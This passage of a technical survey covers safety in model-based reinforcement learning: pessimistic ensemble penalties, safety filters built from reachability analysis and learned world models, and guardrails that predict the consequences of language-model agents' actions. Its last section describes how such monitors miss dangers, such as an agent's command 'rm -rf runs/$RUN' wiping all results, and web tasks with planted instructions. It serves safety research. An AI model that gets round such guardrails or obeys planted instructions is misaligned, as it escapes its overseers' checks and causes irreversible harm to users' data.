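The other method, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), divides all pairs of state and action into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's one-step error for it is guaranteed to be at most α. When a simulated agent reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives the lowest possible reward at every step.

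If rewards lie between −*R*_max and *R*_max, and the model has the starting states right, a policy's predicted return can exceed its true return by at most

2γ*R*_max α / (1 − γ)².

With *R*_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, all returns lie between −100 and 100. An α of 0.001 then limits the overestimate to about 20 points. An α of 0.01 limits it to 198 points, which is almost the whole range, so the guarantee is useless.

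The tested version again uses a substitute for the true error. It trains four networks and treats an action as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold, which the engineer has to tune. In the experiments, the predicted return never substantially exceeded the true one. Without this protection, performance could drop sharply after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors.

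Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This is useful when mistakes are reversible. At the edge of a loading platform, though, one risky action may send the cart over, and a modest penalty for that step might not outweigh the reward. In MOReL, an agent that takes one unknown step loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

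This works only if HALT is worse than continuing. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends uncertain rollouts, but in a state worth zero. An agent that normally earns positive rewards will avoid that state, but one that loses a point every second until it finishes a delivery might head for unfamiliar situations to stop losing points.

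Both methods also assume a known reward function, which gives a predicted fall a low reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee to a variant of MOReL that learns the reward from data.

### Planning against the worst plausible model

Robust planning uses the ensemble without computing an uncertainty score. It treats each model as a possible description of the world and looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case:

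max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫 of *J*_*P*(π),

where 𝒫 is the set of plausible models and *J*_*P*(π) is the return of policy π if model *P* is true. If the real world is in the set, the policy's true return can't be lower than this worst case. Thomas and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they valued each action by its worst predicted next state.

*REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) penalises reliance on uncertain predictions through a game. One player chooses actions to maximise the return, while an adversary tries to minimise it by choosing which of three networks predicts each step. The thesis reports that the resulting policies were more robust to model errors on three small control tasks. Engineers can adjust the degree of pessimism by having the adversary choose at random some of the time. If it always chooses at random, the method is equivalent to using an ordinary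 ensemble.

Letting the adversary switch networks at every step makes the problem easier to solve, but it can make the planner too cautious. Suppose one network predicts that a cart pulls to the left and another predicts that it pulls to the right. The adversary can alternate between them to make the cart swerve from side to side, although neither network predicts this on its own.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan To Predict*, take nearly the opposite approach. They object that ensembles measure uncertainty only after a rollout has entered an uncertain region. Their model learns to favour next states from which it can continue to predict accurately, so its rollouts tend to stay among familiar states. This gives a policy more reliable rollouts to train on, but it could be dangerous when the model is used to foresee disasters. If a braking cart may either stop normally or go into an unfamiliar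 skid, training encourages the model to predict the normal stop too often.

### Shared errors and harmless surprises

The shortcut example shows two ways pessimism can fail. The table compares four routes. The penalised value is the average prediction minus one standard deviation (a weight of 1).

| Route | Predicted returns | Average | Penalised value | Worst prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 8 from all five networks | 8 | 8 | 8 |
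| Shortcut, networks disagree | 11.5, 11.5, 11.5, 11.5, 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Shortcut, networks share an error | 9.85, 9.95, 10, 10.05, 10.15 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.85 |
| Unfamiliar route that is really worth 12 | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 12 | 7.8 | 6 |

When the networks' predictions for the shortcut differ, planning with the penalty and robust planning both avoid it. But if the networks all make the same error, the estimated uncertainty is only 0.1, and both methods choose the shortcut even if it leads over the edge. The guarantees above do not apply then, because the estimated uncertainty is smaller than the true error and the set of models does not include the real world.

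The networks are likely to share errors because they are similar and learn from the same records. If every record comes from a dry day, all five will predict good braking on a wet one, and adding more networks of the same kind won't supply the missing data. Engineers give the networks different starting weights and different batches of data to make their errors less alike, but *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) says some correlation "may be inevitable".

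The last row shows the opposite failure. The planner rejects the unfamiliar route, which is better than the safe one, because the networks give different estimates of how good it is. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their method can treat an action as unknown even where the model is accurate.

Changing the weight λ can't fix both problems. λ would have to be above 20 for the planner to reject the shortcut when the networks share an error. At that weight, an uncertainty of 0.25 adds a penalty of more than 5 points, so the planner would also reject a route that returns 12, even though the networks agree on it almost perfectly.

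### How well disagreement tracks real errors

Recent work mostly assumes that disagreement and error are linked. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that the two are typically highly correlated on out-of-distribution inputs, but cites a 2022 paper for this. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots. Success on a robot is encouraging but indirect evidence of this link, since a policy can work well even if the penalty misses some large errors.

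The most informative measurements come from an older study, in which Lu and colleagues compared several uncertainty measures with the true prediction errors for two simulated robots, a running "half-cheetah" and a hopper. They first tested the models on records from policies that had not produced the training data. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty, selected those whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the simulator. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the measure ranks predictions exactly as their true errors do.

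| Uncertainty measure | Half-cheetah, other records | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall spread of the ensemble, including predicted randomness | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted randomness (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

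For the half-cheetah, all three measures were considerably less accurate on the policies that exploited the model, which is where a penalty matters most. Their accuracy did not drop in this way for the hopper. Two other measures from earlier research had almost no correlation with the true error for the half-cheetah.

Detecting the few very large errors matters more for avoiding disasters. Lu and colleagues tested this by treating the largest 1 per cent of errors as events to detect. The ensemble's spread was higher for a large error than for an ordinary one 93 per cent of the time. But because large errors were rare, most alarms were false. Average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct across different thresholds, was only about 25 per cent.

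The networks also sometimes agreed closely about states and actions far from anything in the training data, so a planner can't treat low disagreement as proof that a situation is familiar. Their predictions in these cases were often right, because they had learned something general about how the robot moves. Penalising disagreement can therefore have an advantage over penalising all unfamiliar actions.

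The errors often came in short spikes from which the rollout recovered, unlike those in Talvitie's golf game. Long rollouts can therefore be useful with a suitable penalty. Lu and colleagues used 20-step rollouts and adjusted the penalty's weight automatically, and their average score was 43 per cent higher than MOPO's.

These results come from deterministic simulations and measure errors in predicting the robot's next state, whether or not those errors would lead to harm. The closest evidence about catastrophes is from Kenton and colleagues, who found that disagreement between networks helped predict them a few steps ahead in CoinRun. Neither study shows how often the networks in an ensemble all make the same fatal mistake.

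### The case for seeking out uncertainty

A pessimistic agent that never leaves familiar situations can't find out whether its caution was justified. It will keep avoiding the route worth 12 because it never collects the records that would make the networks' predictions agree. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy visits situations missing from the records, no method that learns only from those records is guaranteed to match it.

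The alternative is to let the agent explore where its models disagree. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method called PEARL, which begins by choosing actions that lead to the states where its predictions vary most. Chua and colleagues explain that the agent should seek epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce. If it seeks randomness instead, it may keep returning to a gusty corner of the platform where there is nothing more to learn.

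*COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines pessimism and exploration. Its planner simulates several steps for each candidate action and adds up the predicted reward and the disagreement. It penalises disagreement when the agent practises inside the model, so that the policy doesn't learn from unreliable predictions. It rewards disagreement when the agent acts in the real environment, so that the agent collects the data the model needs. On two sets of simulated control tasks, COPlanner performed 17 and 33 per cent better than other model-based methods.

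With a weight of 1, the shortcut on which the networks disagree is worth 7 to such an agent during practice and 13 in the real environment. The agent therefore takes the route that a pessimistic planner would reject. If the fifth network was right and the shortcut is only slow, the agent loses a few points once and learns from the mistake. If the networks disagree about whether the cart will fall, the first attempt may end in a fall that leaves the agent unable to try again.

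Exploration also doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. When all five networks make the same wrong prediction about the shortcut, the bonus for exploring it is only 0.1. The agent may still take the shortcut because its predicted reward is high, but it has no signal that the outcome is uncertain.

An expected-value calculation gives a rough idea of when exploration is worth the risk. Suppose an agent has 100 trips to make. A new route would earn 12 points per trip instead of 8, but has a probability *p* of destroying the cart on the first attempt. If the only loss is the reward from the 100 trips, trying the new route is worthwhile whenever *p* is below one in three. If the accident also does harm equivalent to 100,000 points, *p* has to be below about 0.4 per cent. Agreement among five networks can't establish a probability that low, especially when they were all trained on records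 that contain no accidents.

Exploring uncertain situations is therefore acceptable in a simulator, or wherever the agent can recover from the worst outcome. Elsewhere, there has to be a reason other than the ensemble's predictions to expect that the agent will survive a mistake. The braking test far from the edge meets this condition, because the cart has room to stop even if every network is wrong about the brakes.

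## Safety filters that overrule actions using predicted futures

A safety filter is a separate component that checks every action a planner, a trained policy or a human operator proposes, and replaces the action if it would leave no way to avoid failure. The agent can therefore survive its planner's mistakes. The filter can ignore the task because it only has to work out, for each state, whether some sequence of actions still avoids failure.

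### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, answers this question starting from a failure set that the designer specifies, for example all states in which the cart has gone over the edge of the loading platform. Like the shields described earlier, the method works backwards from this set to find every state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. Engineers call these states the backward reachable tube. The method also computes how much safety margin the agent has left in the other states.

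Many versions allow for disturbances such as wind or uneven grip. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the calculation as a game between the controller and a disturbance that always takes the worst value within set limits. A state is safe only if the controller can avoid failure despite this worst-case disturbance.

Without disturbances, the value *V* of a state follows from the safety Bellman equation,

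*V*(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*s′*) },

where *s′* is the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The function *l* measures the margin to failure, such as the distance to the edge, and is negative once the failure has happened. *V* is therefore the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent always takes the safest action from now on. If *V* is negative, no action avoids failure. An ordinary return adds up rewards, so good steps can make up for a bad one, but a minimum keeps the worst moment however well things go afterwards.

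In a small version of the cart example, the cart moves at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. Every half second, the controller either holds the speed, which takes the cart 5 metres closer to the edge, or brakes until the cart stops or falls. The margin *l* is the distance to the edge in metres, and the designer sets it to −3 for a cart that has fallen. The calculation starts with *V* equal to *l*, then applies the equation to every state in repeated rounds.

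| State | Holding speed leads to | Braking leads to | *l* | *V* after round 1 | *V* after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moving, 12 m from the edge | B | E | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| B: moving, 7 m from the edge | C | D | 7 | 2 | −3 |
| C: moving, 2 m from the edge | D | D | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| D: fallen | D | D | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| E: stopped, 2 m from the edge | E | E | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, the value of state C drops to −3 because both actions there lead to a fall. State B still looks safe because it can lead to C, which had a value of 2 when the round began. In the second round, B's value also drops to −3, because the cart can no longer stop in time even though it is still 7 metres from the edge. A third round changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. State A keeps a value of 2, the distance that would remain if the cart braked at once.

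A filter needs only these values and a prediction of the next state. If the cart is in state A and the planner proposes to hold speed, the filter predicts state B, which has a negative value, and brakes instead. If the planner proposes to brake, the filter predicts state E and allows the action. Real filters usually accept an action only if the predicted state's value exceeds a small positive threshold, which allows for errors and delays.

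Filters usually intervene only near the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that a controller derived directly from *V* never lets the margin shrink, so the cart could never approach the edge. But intervening late is abrupt, because the filter switches from the planner's action to the safest one in a single step. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a smoother alternative that changes the proposed action as little as safety allows, with a setting for how strongly to override it as the system nears the boundary.

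Like a shield, the values are correct only for the dynamics used to compute them. On a wet floor, the cart needs 12.5 metres to stop, so once it is in state A, no action can keep it safe. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a value function that takes the friction, the size of possible disturbances and the shape of the road boundary as inputs, so the same filter can work in different conditions. They used it on a full-scale vehicle near the limit of its grip. With the same racing controller, lap times varied by only 3.1 per cent across three versions of the safety calculation. This suggests that the filter slows the vehicle only a little, but it still needs a good estimate of the friction.

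### Computing the filter inside a learned model

For many failures, nobody can write down the margin or the dynamics. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, a spill may be inevitable before any sweets leave the bag. No simple formula gives the distance to that spill, and the way sweets slide in a soft bag is too complex to capture in equations.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore computes the filter on the latent states of a learned world model. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on the labels supplies *l*. Reinforcement learning then uses only rollouts in the model to find *V* and a fallback policy that picks the safest action, so the robot doesn't have to fail again during this stage.

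The learning algorithm discounts the future, replacing the equation with

*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ) *l*(*z*) + γ min{ *l*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z′*) },

where *z* is a latent state. Discounting ensures that the updates settle on a single answer, but it also gives some weight to the present margin, so a doomed state can look safe. In the cart example with γ = 0.75, the value of state B rises from −3 to about 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of zero would let the cart drive into it. The longer the delay before the failure, the closer γ has to be to 1.

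Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter learned from images of 2,000 random drives. They started the car from 250 states from which the exact solution always avoids the obstacle. The learned fallback policy avoided it from 240 of them and crashed from the other 4 per cent. A policy that learned from the car's true position avoided it from 246, so the filter performed only slightly worse by working from images.

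The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, while *V* had already marked the situation as unrecoverable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. A policy trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over still knocked them over in 18 of 50 attempts. With the filter, it knocked them over in 10 and completed the other 40. SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a violation, had 14 failures at one risk threshold. At a stricter threshold it had 11, but the robot completed only 4 attempts.

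Finally, the team tried the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 random trajectories, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. The team trained a policy to grasp the bag badly by using demonstrations with a bag they had secretly sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy performed equally well with and without the filter.

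The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original, but the model's predictions of how the bag moves did not generalise to them.

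### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

A latent filter can protect only against failures that its model predicts. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car had to avoid a round hazard and a rectangular one, but the training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the model simulated such a drive, it predicted that the car would jump out of the rectangle and reappear in a safe place. A value function trained on predictions like this learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

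Their filter, UNISafe, counts a prediction as a failure if it is too uncertain. It replaces the margin with

min{ *l*(*z*), κ(ε − *u*) },

where *u* is the disagreement of an ensemble about the transition, ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ sets the scale. When *u* exceeds ε, the margin becomes negative, exactly as if the robot had knocked something over. Since *V* works backwards, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help entering unfamiliar territory.

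The disagreement has to be about the step from one state to the next. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not help with the jumping car, because the car reappears somewhere familiar. In a test where the data contained no hazards, a filter that made only this check rated 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe.

To set ε, Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. For a simulated robot that pulls a block out of a stack, it works as follows:

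1. They set aside 100 recorded trajectories that they did not use for training.
2. For each trajectory, they find the level of disagreement that at most 5 per cent of its steps exceed. This level is the trajectory's score.
3. They sort the 100 scores and take the 96th smallest as ε.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Whatever the distribution of the scores, the chance that the new score is no higher than ε is therefore at least 96 in 101, or just over 95 per cent.

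The guarantee limits false alarms, so the filter will rarely flag more than 5 per cent of the steps on familiar trajectories. It does not limit misses, because the calibration uses no unfamiliar situations, and nobody has a representative sample of them. The miss rate depends heavily on the threshold. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3 in the test with the missing hazards, the share of unsafe states rated as safe rose from 5 to 56 per cent.

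The filters were tested on a stack of three blocks from 1,000 random starting positions. The robot had to pull out the middle block and leave the top one resting on the bottom one.

| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Earlier latent filter (Nakamura and colleagues) | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe trained without any failures | 71% | 28% | 1% |
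| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe roughly halved the failures, but it overrode 38 per cent of the policy's actions, against 7 per cent for the earlier filter. The paper reports that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, although the variant in the last row had slightly fewer failures. That variant also left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished, because it treated ordinary randomness as a danger.

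In the car experiments, the area beyond the edge of the map was safe but missing from the data, so UNISafe would have treated it as dangerous. Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty there using the car's true position, information that a real robot would lack.

### Specifying a failure with a picture

The classifier in these filters fixes the definition of failure during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change it by supplying an image of the unwanted outcome, such as sweets lying in a particular part of a table. The margin shrinks as the current latent state gets closer to that image. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure, so the value function learns to handle many definitions of failure.

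Here conformal prediction sets how similar to the image a state must be to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate this threshold on pairs of images that show the same failure, so the guarantee limits missed failures instead of false alarms. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but the filter also applies the threshold to *V*, whose learning errors the calibration did not measure.

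In a simulated driving task, AnySafe kept the car safe for 92 per cent of the starting points from which escape was possible, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed hazard. Comparing raw latent states gave only 84 per cent, so the team trained an extra network to pick out the features relevant to failure, in this case the car's position. That network needs detailed labels. The method is also designed only for failure images like those in the world model's training data, so a user couldn't rely on it to avoid other kinds of failure.

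### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong prediction

UNISafe depends on the ensemble disagreeing where the model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this on a simulated car, using networks trained on 1,500 drives over normal ground. The test added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and was no higher inside the patch than outside. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so they agreed on a position that the car had already passed.

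*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) introduced another filter, ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold during operation. ACoFi compares the learned value with the target used to train that value. Both come from the same world model, so they can match even when the model is wrong. On the slippery patch, the difference between them stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed.

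Cao and Bansal measure the model's prediction error directly. At each step, their filter encodes the new camera image and computes the distance between the resulting latent state and the one the model predicted. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction. The filter searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest *V* and accepts the proposed action only if that state's *V* is above the threshold.

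In the cart example, suppose the model predicts that the moving cart will be 12 metres from the edge after the next step, but recent predictions have been wrong by up to 3 metres. The cart might then be only 9 metres from the edge, too close to stop in time, so the filter brakes now. If recent predictions had been accurate to within 1 metre, the filter would let the cart continue.

Adaptive conformal inference controls the radius. The designer chooses a target miss rate, which is the share of steps in which the error may exceed the radius, such as 20 per cent. The filter keeps a running miss rate α, starting at the target, and uses a larger radius when α is smaller. With the settings Cao and Bansal chose, each miss lowers α by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so one miss in five steps leaves α unchanged. A cap on the radius, calibrated on recorded trajectories, keeps the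 search out of meaningless latent states. The filter starts with the radius at this cap and reduces it as evidence accumulates.

The observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The filter intervened early and steered the car away from the obstacle.

### What the coverage theorem promises

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most

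α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (*T*λ).

Here α is the target miss rate, λ sets how fast the radius adapts and *T* is the number of steps. In the cap's calibration, α_traj is the share of steps in a trajectory that may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the share of trajectories that may break that limit.

In the simulated robot experiments, α was 0.2, α_traj was 0.1, λ was 0.05 and α_cal was 0.05, which makes the last term 17/*T*. In an episode of 100 steps, there is then a 95 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 47 per cent of steps. For episodes of 24 steps or fewer, the limit is above 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. Even for very long episodes, the limit stays above 30 per cent.

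All those steps could come just before an accident, because the theorem limits only their total number. It also concerns prediction errors rather than failures, and a small error near the boundary can cause a crash even though a large one may be harmless. Even if the true next state lies within the radius, *V* is still based on the assumption that everything afterwards follows the original model.

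The theorem also requires new trajectories to resemble the calibration trajectories. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can violate this condition, because it may take recovery actions that the calibration data lack. A slippery patch also violates it, unless the calibration data include such patches. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of situation that motivated the method, so evidence that the method works there has to come from experiments.

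In one of those experiments, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, of which 1,286 were failures. With only the model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the other methods. Cao and Bansal then delayed the camera images or changed the length of the model's time steps. With these added errors, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often wrongly flagged ordinary situations as unfamiliar and stalled. The new filter had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original latent filter.

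The team compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The runs replayed recorded actions, half from successful throws and half from failed ones. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When camera images were delayed by ten steps, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best. Its search for the worst latent state took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the other filters took, but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

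### What a filter loses when safe and unsafe states look alike

A latent state may omit the information that makes an action dangerous. The filter then has to treat a safe situation and an unsafe one the same way, so adjusting its threshold does not help.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this loss from recorded actions labelled as safe or hazardous. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. If a cell contains 50 safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 50 safe actions to refuse the hazardous one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no recorded hazard.

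Mootz and colleagues tested three filter designs on a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. One filter used the planner's own latent state, another used a world model also trained to predict safety, and the third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept at most 2 per cent of hazards, setting the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score among 598 hazards, one from each recorded episode that contained any.

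| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| From a model also trained on safety | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's latent state did not include the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, the ball and the proposed action were the same, but the block's position made the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

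This filter still accepted only about 2 per cent of all hazards, in line with its calibration, because it could detect those that involved walls. But it accepted 15 per cent of the hazards due to the block. A guarantee about the average hazard can therefore hold even when the filter misses a much higher share of one type, which is a serious problem if that type does the most harm.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of its runs ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent in contact with the block. With the separate safety encoder, these figures fell to 6 and 1 per cent. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, partly because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

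The overlap figures depend on how finely the cells divide the data. For the safety encoder, the overlap was 52 to 54 per cent with half as many latent cells and 37 per cent with twice as many. A trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a cell, which is how it refused only 16 per cent of safe actions. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's. The 2 per cent limit may not hold for the planner's actions, because planners tend to choose actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

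### Where the filters leave the agent unprotected

Observed errors help only if they appear while the failure can still be avoided. While the cart holds its speed on a wet floor, the model predicts its position correctly, so the filter measures no error and shrinks its radius. The wet floor makes a difference only when the cart brakes. If the filter waits until the cart is 10 metres from the edge, the distance it needs to stop on a dry floor, the first evidence of weak braking appears when the cart can no longer stop in time. Even then, after a tenth of a second of braking, the cart's speed is only 0.1 metres per second higher than predicted, which is too small a difference to indicate danger clearly. A filter that intervenes only at the boundary does not test the brakes earlier, when the cart is still far from the edge.

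The failure classifier is another weak point, because *V* depends on the classifier's margin. If the classifier doesn't recognise a certain kind of failure, *V* won't reflect it even when the world model predicts it perfectly. The classifiers in these experiments learned from few failures. Seo and colleagues had only 90 for a real robot that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, and Nakamura and colleagues had 150 deliberate spills. Calibration needs failures too. To guarantee that a filter accepts at most a fraction δ of hazards, the method that Mootz and colleagues use requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, which is 49 for a limit of 2 per cent and 9,999 for a limit of one in 10,000. Such a sample will rarely exist for disasters that are too harmful to cause on purpose.

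Treating unfamiliar situations as failures partly makes up for a lack of failure examples in the training data. In the block-pulling test, UNISafe prevented some failures even when it trained without any such examples, though fewer than when it trained with them.

The fallback policy usually learns from the same model as *V*, so a single error can affect both. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, *V* rates a lost state as safe and the fallback policy brakes too late. The filter may also detect the danger in time but choose an action that doesn't work, as may have happened with the M&M's. Seo and colleagues therefore propose that the robot stop and ask a person for help if the ensemble is also too uncertain about the fallback action. A robot arm beside a Jenga tower can do this, but a car on a slippery road can't simply stop.

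Mootz and colleagues used a fixed rule, braking, instead of a learned fallback policy. In all 2,500 simulated runs they checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. Developers can test a rule like this without relying on the world model. But many tasks have no such rule. For example, once a robot has jerked an open bag of sweets upwards by the closed end, holding still won't keep the sweets in.

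## Software agents that predict consequences before acting

A language-model agent that operates a computer can usually stop and wait without making anything worse, unlike a robot holding an open bag of sweets, which might spill them. But a single short command can do permanent damage, so the agent has to stop before the command runs.

To check an action before the agent takes it, a language model acting as the world model reads the current screen or terminal text, the recent history and the proposed action, and predicts in writing what the action will change. A judge, often the same language model, then compares the predicted change with the task and a list of safety rules. If the judge finds no problem, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the agent revises the action and submits it again, or stops and asks a person. Researchers call this kind of safety filter a guardrail. It relies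 on the language model to recognise the point of no return from a description, whereas the filters for robots find that point by working backwards from failure.

### One deletion, predicted correctly and incorrectly

Suppose an agent has to delete the results of a test run, stored in the folder `runs/test7`. It proposes the command `rm -rf runs/$RUN`, where the variable RUN should contain the name test7. But the agent set RUN in a terminal window it has since closed, so the variable is unset in the current one. The shell, the program that interprets commands, replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the command would become `rm -rf runs/` and delete the results of every run without asking for confirmation.

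A good world model predicts that the command will delete the whole folder because the agent set the variable in a different window. The judge blocks the command because the task concerned only one run. The agent then writes out the full path and deletes the right folder.

A worse model finds the variable in the history but misses the change of window, so it predicts that the command will delete only `test7`. The judge reasons correctly from this prediction, which matches the task, and approves the command. The agent then deletes everything.

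The terminal prints nothing in either case, which is the problem with deletions that Long and colleagues described. A model can correctly predict the empty output without predicting the loss of files, so a guardrail needs a model that predicts which files will be deleted.

This uncertainty is epistemic, and the agent can easily remove it by printing the variable or listing the folder first. A standard shell setting also makes any command with an unset variable fail instead of running. Neither precaution needs a world model, but the agent has to realise that a precaution is necessary.

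Current models often get such details wrong. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tested 16 models by having a language model judge their predicted observations against real ones. The best, *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s own, scored 58.7 out of 100 overall and 57.7 on terminal tasks. Factual correctness was the weakest of the five qualities judged. The judge also accepted any plausible contents for files that the agent had not created. That is reasonable for a simulator in which agents practise, but a guardrail needs accurate information about the files actually in the folder.

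Models seem to predict consequences more accurately when asked for the important ones separately. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the terminal output of machine-learning programs before they run. When the model also had to fill in separate fields, such as the type of any error, agreement with the real output rose from 59.4 to 62.8 per cent.

### SafePred's short-term and long-term predictions

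*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that use desktop programs and websites. Its motivating example is an agent that changes the computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The change would pass a check of its immediate result because the project then works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

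Before each action, SafePred's world model receives the current screen as structured text, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and the safety rules. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, create obstacles or make irreversible changes. The long-term prediction is a general description because Chen and colleagues consider simulating one screen after another too unreliable.

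The model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed procedure converts this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks whose pages contain planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o. The table compares SafePred with a general safety prompt and with HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail that checks actions against the rules without predicting their consequences.

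| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules kept | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules kept | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but the evidence for its long-term predictions is limited. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve delayed harm. The agent kept the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, a difference of three tasks. With the general safety prompt, the agent also kept the rules in all 44, but it completed only one of the tasks.

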